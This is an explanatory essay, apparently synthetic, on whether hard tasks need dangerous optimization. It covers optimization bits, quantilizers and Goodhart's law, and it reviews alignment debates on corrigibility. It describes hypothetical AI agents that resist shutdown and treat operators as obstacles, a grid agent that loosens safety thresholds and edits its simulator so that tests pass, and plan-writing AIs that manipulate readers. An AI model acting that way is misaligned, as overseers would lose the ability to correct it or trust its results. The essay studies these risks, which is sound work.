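# Whether accomplishing hard, high-value tasks requires dangerous amounts of optimization

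## What the question is and how optimization is measured

Finding a new drug is a search. A chemist starts from an enormous range of possible molecules, nearly all of them useless or poisonous, and has to find one that treats the disease and is safe to take. Something has to narrow that range, whether a theory of the disease, a robot that screens compounds by the thousand, or an AI system that proposes molecules and predicts their effects. Proving a theorem is a similar search, because nearly every string of logical steps fails to prove it and the mathematician has to find one that works.

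The question is how hard an AI system must search to accomplish difficult, high-value tasks, and whether searching that hard makes it dangerous. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend, disagree. Some argue that any AI able to solve the hardest scientific or strategic problems must search so hard for whatever works that it will also find solutions its operators would hate. Others reply that most valuable work breaks into steps that each need little search, or that a system can search hard in places where doing so is harmless. Several plans for getting safely through the arrival of powerful AI depend on the answer, because they involve using a deliberately limited system to accomplish some valuable feat. In the most ambitious versions, that feat is a "pivotal act", which stops anyone else from later causing a catastrophe with their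 own AI.

### Counting in bits

Both sides talk about amounts of search, so they need a unit. The usual one comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His recipe takes a ranking of outcomes from worse to better and some way of measuring how many outcomes there are, which for a finite list can be plain counting. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. That fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well or better. The amount of optimization is the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal:

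bits of optimization = log₂ (1 ÷ chance that a random pick does at least as well)

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 candidate molecules and a test that ranks them. Picking the best one takes 10 bits of optimization, because it is one in 1,024 and 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Settling for the hundredth best takes about 3.4 bits, and settling for the 512th takes 1. Each additional bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits is a one-in-a-million target, as Yudkowsky noted in an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), and 40 bits is about one in a trillion.

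Bits of optimization depend only on how outcomes are ranked, so the same number of bits can correspond to a large or a small improvement. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed definitions, points out that reaching the second best of three outcomes scores the same whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Bits also don't measure effort. A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier post objected that, if one ignores the time and the number of trials, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries everything. Yudkowsky's own answer in that post was to divide by the resources used, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for optimization that is efficient in this sense. He concedes in both posts that nobody can compute the figure exactly outside small, formal domains, so most numbers of bits in this debate are rough comparisons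 of size.

### Bits relative to what?

A "random pick" must be drawn from a base distribution, which consists of the options the selector chooses from and their probabilities. Changing the base distribution can greatly change the measured amount of optimization.

Suppose one in a trillion possible compounds would treat a certain disease. Finding one by blind guessing takes about 40 bits of optimization. If one in eight serious proposals from a pharmacologist who has worked on the disease for twenty years would succeed, picking a successful one from her proposals takes 3 bits, even though the molecule may be the same. Yudkowsky made a similar point about people's intuitions. A solution that looks obvious to a human, and so seems to need hardly any optimization, may be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find.

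The other 37 bits come from earlier search, including the pharmacologist's education, her failed projects and the work of everyone she learned from. They count toward the total search it took for humanity to get the drug, but the 3 bits are the relevant measure of how hard she is optimizing today and how far that could take her into unfamiliar options.

Measured optimization also depends on the surroundings. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same person with the same wish would score very differently in the two places. The commenter thought that choosing the right default distribution was basically the whole problem. That may overstate it, but a claim that some task "needs 40 bits" means little without a stated default distribution.

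### Painting one car pink

A natural remedy for worries about strong search is to build a system that searches less strongly. *Mild optimization*, an article on the alignment wiki Arbital, gives the example of an operator who asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while an unrestrained one might go on to fill galaxies with pink cars, or spend vast resources on the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Taylor et al. (2016) listed mild optimization as an open problem in the field, describing it as designing systems that pursue their goals "without trying too hard".

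Mildness differs from having little effect on the world. According to Arbital, an AI told to keep its side effects low might try as hard as it could to drive them to zero, with strange results. A mild system would get the side effects fairly low and stop there.

This sounds like *satisficing*, an idea Herbert Simon introduced in economics in 1955. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) defines it as searching for an option that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing. Arbital shows why an AI that satisfices need not be mild, even though it accepts a "good enough" option.

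Capping a system's score does not cap the effort it has reason to make. For example, a system might get 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Because the world is uncertain, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still has a higher expected score than a plan with a 0.999 chance. If the system maximizes its expected score, it always has a reason to do more, such as painting spare cars, guarding them and protecting the guards.

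The repair is to let the system accept any plan whose expected score is at least 0.95. It may then stop early, but it doesn't have to. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets the threshold, however extreme its steps, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the modest plan. Worse, the system could meet the threshold by building a second AI that maximizes, or by rewriting itself as one, and that may even be the easy way. Arbital's article therefore requires a mild system to count the optimization done by anything it builds. The best-known attempt at a rule with this property is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution.

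### Goodhart's law and hidden cost

A hard search for a good drug can hurt people because of the goal it is given. People can rarely write down everything they want, so they give a system a stated goal, a score to raise, that stands in for their wishes but leaves some of them out. A *hidden cost* is harm that an action causes but the stated goal doesn't count. In the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor's example is a software agent that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

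Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a more detailed case. A utility company has an AI agent maintain an energy grid's software and scores it on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which sensors trigger when a reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. It also edits the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests.

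Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and that Marilyn Strathern later generalized the point. The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* gives the standard wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which made line counts a worse guide to productive work than they had been.

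*Goodhart's Curse* also uses a small calculation to explain why the strength of the search matters. An agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value from ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and the estimates are typically off by $100. Although no estimate is biased, the highest one belongs to a bad action about nine times in ten, because only the estimates with large errors can be very high. Adding more options makes this worse, since each is another chance for a large error. An agent that searches more widely for the highest score is therefore more likely to choose an action it has badly overestimated, even without any malice.

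*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reports a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward makes it possible to raise the expected score while lowering what the designer really wanted. The proof doesn't show that this must happen, and in some ordinary cases harder selection keeps increasing the true value. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which the score and the true value both follow bell curves and are positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the top scorer out of 1,024 options lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in score and 1.6 in true value. Out of a million options, the figures are roughly 4.9 and 2.4. The score overstates the true value by more and more, but the true value still rises, and picking the top scorer remains the best policy. The article acknowledges that nobody has convincingly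 written out the exact conditions for the curse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce performance on the real target; the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

### Three claims

The argument that hard tasks require dangerous optimization combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that hard tasks take a great deal of optimization, the second is that a single system has to do that optimization, and the third is that this amount of optimization does serious harm or is likely to. People often argue for one of these claims and conclude all three.

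The claim about the total is trivially true from some starting points. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains on the order of 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, so even a wooden wagon takes a huge number of bits when measured against random arrangements, and no one thinks making wagons endangers the world. The claim is informative only when measured against a more demanding baseline, such as the plans a competent human expert would come up with. It is then an open question how many bits beyond expert practice a new drug or a new proof requires.

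Where the optimization happens is a separate question from how much there is, because the total can be spread across many people. When a reader asked Yudkowsky how much of a car's quality one car-maker could take credit for, he answered that a nuclear power plant takes more than one crew of humans. He said "it takes an economy and a history of science", with a good deal of extra effort concentrated at the end. Nobody in that chain had to be an exceptionally powerful optimizer. The same question arises with machines. Yudkowsky remarks that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had to do their work only once, while the program had to search afresh in every game.

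With modern AI, part of the search happens in training, when an algorithm adjusts a model until it scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when a trained model will itself be an optimizer, which they call mesa-optimization, and what objective it will then have. A model that gets mostly knowledge and good habits from training may need little search to do its work, like the pharmacologist with her 3 bits. But if the model runs its own search, much of the optimization happens inside the model, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

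The theory of danger is most precise for extreme optimization. Marklund and colleagues model an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever policy maximizes a fixed stated goal about outcomes. They compare it with a policy that contains no information, such as the output of an untrained neural network. A robot following that policy falls over and is useless but harmless. Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information the stated goal must convey about the designer's real wishes for the agent to stay above a safety threshold set no higher than that harmless baseline. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list because most will turn out to be unattainable. For an AI that maintains software, they suggest that identifying one outcome would take terabytes and that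 the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is far from how human wishes work. The result extends to clusters of outcomes that share a value, but other kinds of generalization are left to future work. The theorem also assumes a perfect maximizer, so it describes the limit of strong search and doesn't show what happens at 10 or 40 bits of optimization.

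What happens short of the limit is less clear. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) say that when a system learns from rewards, optimizing an imperfect goal past some critical point can be expected to lower performance on the true goal. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot locate this point in advance and should therefore set a principled cap on optimization. Their argument supports caution but leaves open whether finding a drug requires optimizing past that point.

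Marklund and colleagues also prove a somewhat reassuring result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If a penalty holds the agent close to the harmless baseline, some amount of optimization pressure can beat that baseline even when the designer conveys very little about what she wants. But the theorem sets no minimum on the gain, which could be far too small to include a cure for cancer, their example of a task worth giving to an AI without knowing how to do it.

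Experiments on language models, contests with opponents, and the history of science and engineering are mainly evidence about total and location. They show how much selection a hard result took and how many people, programs, or steps shared the work. Theorems about imperfect goals, mathematics done by machines, and the behavior of deployed AI agents are mainly evidence about danger, because they show when strong search causes hidden harm and when it harms no one.

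## The argument that hard tasks need dangerous search, and the main replies

Yudkowsky and his critics worked out much of the argument in public, in a series of text conversations in late 2021. In the first, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed whether an AI could do something world-changing while staying mostly harmless. Ngo thought it might, and Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated and added notes.

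Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one point as his main argument, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions. He also stressed that he was describing what happens by default. He thinks almost any kind of mind is possible in principle, but he expects the first powerful systems that current methods produce to be dangerous unless people do a lot of difficult work to prevent it. With that qualification, the argument has four steps:

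1. Among all possible plans, those that achieve a hard outcome are very rare.
2. Finding one takes a search that predicts what each action will lead to and routes around obstacles.
3. A search that routes around obstacles treats people's attempts to stop or redirect it as more obstacles.
4. The danger therefore lies in the work, and it is present whatever does the work.

Alignment researchers call the kind of search in step 2 "consequentialist reasoning". The term refers to how a system chooses its actions, not to the ethical theory of consequentialism.

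### How rare are the plans that work?

Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, uses a lightly fictionalized conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth, to explain why good plans are rare. Nearly all possible plans for curing cancer would fail. In Wentworth's view, most of the ones that might work involve acquiring resources, since resources help with almost anything, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people. Human values are complicated, so a plan chosen only because it works is unlikely to respect them. Someone who asks an AI for 100 plans and expects half of them to be reasonable underestimates how many possible plans there are.

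It is close to a tautology that working plans for hard tasks are rare, because we call a task hard when most of the plans people readily think of fail. Soares pointed out in his notes on the 2021 dialogue that if a short series of simple actions could do the job, people could just get started.

How rare good plans are is an empirical question, and commenters on Raemon's post disagreed about whether it matters. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought it mattered little. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection if one in 100 is good and about 33 if one in ten billion is, and he saw no qualitative difference between the two. Anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can train a model to imitate those judgments and then search for plans that the model rates highly.

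Another commenter, habryka, objected that judging a plan might take ten hours of thought. If one plan in a hundred million is good, a person would need about 100,000 years to find one (at 33 bits, about ten million years). Steinhardt replied that a system can learn from comparisons long before anyone sees a success. Researchers once taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people say which of two attempts looked more like one. Habryka agreed that this helps but doubted that it helps enough, since it is very hard to build a self-driving car that never crashes even though crashes are easy to recognize.

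A third commenter, JBlack, gave a better reason to care about the number: the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one in every million harmful plans. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, it will approve 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰, it will approve 10⁴⁴ harmful plans for each good one. Steinhardt answered that people can combine several checks, and JBlack replied that the checks tend to fail together.

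Nobody in the exchange knew the ratio for any real task, and it depends on the base distribution of plans. Harmful plans may well vastly outnumber good ones among all physically possible plans for curing cancer, but they surely don't among the plans a competent research hospital would propose. Wentworth's further claim that most working plans are unfriendly is therefore a conjecture about a set of plans that no real system samples uniformly.

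### Does finding them take goal-directed search?

Yudkowsky's idea of search includes more than deliberate planning. A cat catches mice in many surroundings, although it may be hard to point to the part of its brain that does the searching. Evolution and past failures have adjusted many small parts of the cat so that together they lead to a caught mouse. Yudkowsky counts this as search because the result stays the same when the circumstances change.

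Soares applied this idea to plans. If someone had forced GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, to write a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would have included impossible actions and steps that worked against each other. For example, trading five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges loses an orange. In Soares's account, a plan works only to the extent that its steps fit together and respond to circumstances. He and Yudkowsky call a plan with these properties consequentialist, so the claim that good plans are consequentialist is nearly true by definition.

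Commenting on Raemon's post, Soares added that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. A biologist chooses each experiment in light of the last one, and a plan covering every possible result would have too many branches to write down. So a usable plan has to include something that reasons as the results come in. Richard Korzekwa wondered in reply whether a short set of instructions might still let a weak chess player beat an expert once, by exploiting regularities in the expert's play that nobody had noticed. Soares accepted that some plans can be shortened without including a full reasoner.

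Ngo's main reply was that an AI's understanding of the world could be far more advanced than its agency, which he defined as having large-scale motivations and pursuing them over long periods. Humans have both, but he attributed their agency to their particular history. Their ancestors had to survive all day in a harsh environment and lived in groups that rewarded seeking power. Genes also carry little knowledge, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch, which favors flexible pursuit of goals. An AI trained on scientific questions would face much less of this pressure. Ngo imagined one trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in data but would lose track of what it was doing after a week.

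Yudkowsky replied that training for one ability tends to bring closely related ones, just as a system that learns to drive red cars can drive blue ones. He noted that limits like the one Ngo imagined may not hold, since one language model trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (word fragments) worked on about 4,000. When Ngo suggested that a system could have just a little ability to reason about its effects on the world, Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than the underlying machinery. He compared this to asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine, which is not much different from asking them for millions. But he made a partial exception for theorems whose proofs a computer can check. He thought a fairly shallow system might prove one mildly beyond human reach, though he wasn't sure it would work.

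That exception suggests that the argument doesn't apply to every hard task. Ngo made this point most clearly in a comment on Raemon's post, where he suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The reasoning has the same structure each time, but it is plainly wrong for chess, because chess programs are superhuman and harmless. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Nothing in the argument determines where between these two tasks it starts to hold, or whether it holds for curing cancer.

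One commenter, DaemonicSigil, proposed that the danger depends on how tricky a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is tricky but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Running a company with a real product and many competitors is both tricky and entangled, and DaemonicSigil thought that an AI able to outwit its competitors would be close to realizing that it could outwit people in general. Ngo agreed about the two factors but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil acknowledged that nobody knows the exact threshold.

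#### Planning tasks and design tasks

Planning differs from design on the question of entanglement. A planning task is to find a series of actions that will bring about some result in the world, such as getting a new drug approved and delivered to patients. A design task is to find an object that meets a specification, such as a molecule that binds to a certain protein. Both can require an enormous search, but the options in a design task are objects, not ways of dealing with the operators.

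Donald Hobson, another commenter on Raemon's post, gave an example of an exhaustive search that is safe because its options are limited. With unlimited computing power, one could simulate every arrangement of 100 atoms and pick the smallest that works as an OR gate, a basic component of computers. No arrangement of 100 atoms is complicated enough to be dangerous, but a search over very large arrangements might find one that contained a computer running an AI.

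Yudkowsky accepts that the distinction matters. When Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology (here, molecule-sized machines that could build a computer) differs from predicting how proteins fold, Yudkowsky said the question might be a crux. If the two tasks were hard in the same way, people could perhaps design the nanotechnology with the next version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, which would be just as safe as the current one. He doesn't think they are. His usual example is machines that spread through the open air and melt the world's computer chips. He argues that these would have to handle many real-world complications, so designing them would involve much of the difficulty of planning.

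A pharmaceutical molecule is an easier case, because its designer can specify in advance much of what it must do and test it in a laboratory. The claim that hard tasks need consequentialist search is therefore nearly true by definition for plans that must work despite unexpected events, but for designs it is an empirical claim and sometimes false.

### Lasers, fog and the off switch

A system that is good at getting around obstacles may also get around the people who try to switch it off. Soares explained why by analogy to a laser, which may need to refocus in fog and redirect its beam when mirrors are in the way to hit a small, distant target. A plan that has to reach a narrow outcome in an unpredictable world similarly needs ways of getting back on course.

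Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like redirecting the beam with a mirror. Operators want the plan to correct for every disturbance except the ones they cause. Soares called this "a very unnatural sort of object", and Yudkowsky replied emphatically that it was a good analogy.

Researchers call the willingness to accept such interference corrigibility. Yudkowsky's evidence that it conflicts with powerful planning comes partly from attempts to reconcile the two. He described workshops where people spent days trying to design systems that would let their operators shut them down without steering the operators into doing so. Other participants found a flaw in every design. In a later conversation from the same series, between Shah and Yudkowsky, Soares said that MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict was only superficial and had failed. Some designs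 gave the AI an incentive to get itself switched off, and others made it willing to bet at absurd odds that nobody would switch it off. Failed attempts by a small group are evidence that the problem is difficult, but they don't show that it has no solution, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that they do.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher summarizing the debate for his newsletter, agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that people will build systems that produce such plans. But he argued that this reasoning is dangerous only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal. If an AI steers firmly toward something people really want, its ability to get around obstacles is a benefit.

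He pointed to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to show that good behavior and strong planning can go together. In this theoretical design, an AI is uncertain about what people want and learns about it from their behavior. It therefore has reasons to ask useful questions, to avoid irreversible actions while it is uncertain, and to start with actions that are good on any reading of people's wishes. It still maximizes an expected score, so it gives up none of its planning power.

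Yudkowsky answered that this AI listens to people only while it is still learning what they want, and that once it is confident, it will not let them switch it off. That would be disastrous if it had reached the wrong conclusion, and he said nobody knows how to set its starting assumptions so that it reaches the right one. Shah agreed that the design would not accept a shutdown and was not a solution. He claimed only that a powerful planner can be aimed at helping.

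Shah then asked whether Soares, if he were much more intelligent, could write a plan that helped an alien civilization and stayed open to the aliens' corrections. Soares said he could but wouldn't be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger must come from the planner's motives. Soares largely accepted this. He said that having a powerful optimizer that only produced correctable plans for whatever goal it was given would mostly solve the problem, and that "aiming the powerful optimizer is the hard bit."

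That exchange narrows the disagreement. Strong search resists interference if its goal conflicts with what the operators want and doesn't include deferring to them. Whether training produces such a goal is an empirical question. Soares expects it to, because every problem an AI faces rewards the habits of effective problem-solving, while human values are hardly present in those problems. Shah countered that internet text is full of human values and that training on human feedback is not far removed from them.

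### Why only proposing plans might not help

In his dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested an apparently easy safeguard, which is to build an AI that only writes plans, so that people can read each one and decide whether to carry it out. Yudkowsky thought this would help only a little.

Ngo asked whether a planning system could avoid being consequentialist about the plans it produced. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is by nature a route to some outcome. In a later conversation with Shah, he applied the phrase more broadly, to the hope that safely weak systems could do work strong enough to save the world. In his view, an AI that did better alignment research than humans would be dangerous whatever method it used, because that work is so powerful.

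Yudkowsky argued that it makes little difference if a person reads an AI's plan and carries it out. If an AI designs a dangerous molecular machine, it hardly matters whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email. A person who follows a plan they can't fully understand is carrying out the AI's actions for it. Soares made the same point with a plan for a Silicon Valley startup that would succeed almost every time anyone followed it, because it explained how to find and exploit each competitor's psychological weaknesses. Such a plan would be alarming even if it came from something with no goals. Yudkowsky's own thought experiment was a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind but outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips.

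Ngo proposed a system that plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But he argued that an operator could make the same system a dangerous planner just by giving it the real world as its hypothetical, and that a plan that would kill or manipulate its readers in the imagined situation might also do so in the real one. Ngo also asked about an AI that devoted 99% of its effort to the problem and 1% to manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designing nanotechnology devoted even 1% of its effort to how to kill its operators, the result would be lethal.

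He thought a written plan was more dangerous the harder the AI had to work to find it. Some plans would be safe, and he joked that he could safely build a program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" But he thought people could already have made any plan easy enough to be safe.

In Shah and Yudkowsky's conversation, Shah gave what is probably the best reply to this, which is that a safeguard only has to work up to the level of ability that the job requires. For example, if an AI only writes plans, a plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads. Writing such a plan takes more intelligence than causing the same catastrophe directly. Shah thought there was a real chance that such measures would hold long enough for an AI to do something decisive.

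Yudkowsky asked for specific examples because he suspected that optimists picture a powerful system when judging usefulness and a weak one when judging safety. Shah offered three. An AI could inspect another AI's internal workings and label them in terms people understand, rewrite a neural network as readable code, or look for inputs that make another system misbehave. Yudkowsky said that people had always planned to do such things and that this work wouldn't be enough. Better tools for looking inside an AI might provide stronger evidence that it was planning to kill people, but no way to stop it.

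The two men disagree about whether an AI becomes useful enough before it becomes too dangerous to control. The claim that the danger lies in the work assumes that the AI becomes too dangerous first. Yudkowsky is confident in that order because he has in mind a task as large as a pivotal act. The order could easily be different for someone who wants a cancer drug or a readable neural network.

His point about human readers also depends on how well they can check what they are given. It is strong for a plan whose effects nobody can predict, and much weaker for a short proof or a molecule that a laboratory can test. Soares added, in a comment on Raemon's post, that saying an AI "only generates plans" mostly shifts the question to what kind of reasoning the plan calls for when people carry it out, and why that reasoning would lead to good results.

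### Wanting things in the behaviorist sense

By 2023, some people thought that language models seemed to want very little, and they asked when those who had expected AI to behave like a determined agent would admit it. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the AI of the time was also poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects. He claimed that wanting little and being poor at long tasks were the same fact.

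He used "want" in what he called the behaviorist sense, which concerns only what a system does. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, he said that nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. A chess program already has a little of this quality, because it steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent does.

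Long projects constantly run into surprises, so a system that finishes them must keep returning to its target rather than change direction each time. Soares called this connection "almost tautological", which is accurate given his definition of wanting.

He also argues that the target an AI keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good food, warmth and admiring friends, and they invented birth control when they could. An AI might likewise end up with a mix of aims that only overlapped with its training goal. By then, its developers would have built something that excels at removing obstacles to its plans, and when they tried to shut it down, they would be "just another wrench" thrown into those plans.

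The almost tautological part of this argument doesn't establish the alarming part by itself, because an AI can be persistent about one class of obstacles without being persistent about all of them. A chess program overcomes the obstacles its opponent creates but does nothing when someone reaches for the power switch, because the switch isn't part of the game it models. Soares needs the additional claim that an AI able to complete long projects in the open world will represent its operators as obstacles and have a reason to remove them. That claim is plausible because the open world, unlike a chess game, includes the operators, but it has to be tested.

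A later review of Soares's post made a similar criticism. The reviewer agreed with the basic insight, comparing it to noticing that a cheese shredder also ruins sponges, but thought the post didn't show that disaster was likely and listed three ways it might be avoided. An AI might want both to finish its project and to act with integrity, as people often do, and might act on the second desire when the two conflict. Its drive to finish might have been built so that betraying its operators never looked attractive, even in new situations. Or people might choose not to build AIs that complete long projects on their own, for instance by keeping a human in the loop.

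The last possibility leads to another objection, that a model could give excellent advice on each step of a long project without having the project's success as a goal. Someone asks it what to do next, follows the advice, reports what happened and asks again. The model carries no goal from one question to the next. Soares had partly anticipated this in his 2021 notes, where he wrote that a human and an AI who keep revising a plan together still amount to a consequentialist plan if they succeed.

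Both points can be right. The person and the model together keep returning to a target, so in the behaviorist sense the pair wants something. But if the person holds the target, the person can drop it, and the model has no reason to prevent that. If a program replaces the person and keeps prompting the model for the next step, the combined system wants things in Soares's sense, and its safety depends on what the program is set to pursue and whether it stops when asked.

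### Does the argument describe the first powerful systems?

In his next conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo raised a more general doubt. He agreed that highly consequentialist systems would be very dangerous, but questioned how much we can learn from this one abstraction about the period before such systems exist. He thought Yudkowsky had made this kind of mistake before. In 2008, Yudkowsky had argued that AI would become extremely powerful by repeatedly improving itself. Deep learning then made great progress in a less exciting way, through the use of much more computing power. Ngo thought that anyone who had known in 2008 that a surprise of this kind was coming should have relied less on the theory of self-improvement.

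Yudkowsky replied that his theory had not been wrong about its own subject, but that something else had happened first. He agreed that another surprise was quite possible but thought it unreasonable to count on the particular surprise that would make AI safe. Ngo answered that an argument for extinction needs the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant, and that an argument that is correct about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it leaves this premise unstated. Soares suggested that a crux was whether "non-scary cognition" could be enough to end the period of greatest danger.

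Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, prompted further debate. One side held that today's AI seems to act mostly from habits shaped by training, and that nobody had given a strong argument why it couldn't stay that way. Similarly, human experts in established fields see the right move and make it, while novices tend to work out the consequences of each option and often get them wrong.

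The other side replied that cases where people reason badly about consequences are weak evidence of how powerful such reasoning can be. They saw better evidence in fierce competition, where resources are not artificially limited and a few participants succeed spectacularly. On this view, the power of consequentialism doesn't depend on how any particular AI is built, and it would remain even if current training methods didn't produce consequentialist systems for some time. But Ngo was asking whether those methods do produce such systems. If systems built from trained habits can cure diseases or make alignment research much faster in the meantime, people may get a great deal of what they need before they have to direct a powerful consequentialist system.

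## Why the quantilizer's safety guarantee fails when good solutions are rare

If moderate search can meet people's needs, they will want a rule that keeps a system's search moderate, preferably with a proof that it works. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the best-known candidate. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human operator might take, and ranks them by the stated goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, with the actions in that fraction weighted as they were in the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top tenth. If q is 1, the system imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action available.

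MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper uses cancer to illustrate the quantilizer's appeal. An AI told to lower cancer rates might do so by raising the rate of another fatal disease. People almost never try this, so a quantilizer based on human actions is unlikely to try it either. Taylor proved how unlikely such actions are, and her proof also shows when the protection fails.

### Deriving the bound

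Suppose an operator would take a certain action 2% of the time, and the action ranks in the top tenth. A 0.1-quantilizer drops the other nine tenths of the probability and scales up the rest by ten, so it takes this action 20% of the time. Actions below the cutoff fall to zero. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over, which is also never more than ten times what it had. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the general rule as a lemma:

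quantilizer's probability of an action ≤ base probability of that action ÷ q

Now multiply both sides by the action's hidden cost, and add up the results over all actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side becomes the base distribution's expected hidden cost divided by q:

quantilizer's expected hidden cost ≤ base distribution's expected hidden cost ÷ q

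A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much hidden harm, on average, as sampling from the base distribution would, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

The quantilizer can reach this limit. Suppose one of ten equally likely actions has a hidden cost of $1,000 and the others have none, making the average cost $100. If the harmful action scores highest, a 0.1-quantilizer always takes it, incurring ten times the average cost.

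Taylor assumes that whatever the stated goal leaves out can only be harmful or neutral. The proof requires this because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so hidden costs can never be negative. If some actions also have hidden benefits, a base distribution may look harmless on average only because its benefits offset its harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee still holds if the hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

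Taylor also proved that, under her assumption, no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. To see why, suppose an adversary knows the system's strategy and can put the hidden cost on any action, as long as the average under the base distribution stays the same. The adversary will put all of it on the action whose probability the strategy has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is 50, the expected hidden cost is 50 times the base distribution's. So a designer who wants to limit the increase to a factor of ten can't raise any action's probability by more than that. She gets the highest expected score within this limit by raising the probability of the highest-scoring action tenfold, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which gives a 0.1-quantilizer.

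The same reasoning counts against a popular alternative, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to a human. Such an agent usually chooses a single action. If people rarely take that action, the agent makes it far more likely than a person would, and the worst-case harm increases correspondingly. A designer can improve on the quantilizer's guarantee only by assuming more about which actions are harmful.

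### A one-in-a-billion task

Suppose the base distribution consists of a human expert's proposals, one in a billion of which would solve the task. To succeed reliably, a quantilizer must discard nearly all the failures, so q has to be close to one in a billion. With q at two in a billion, it succeeds half the time, and with q at one in a million, it succeeds once in a thousand picks.

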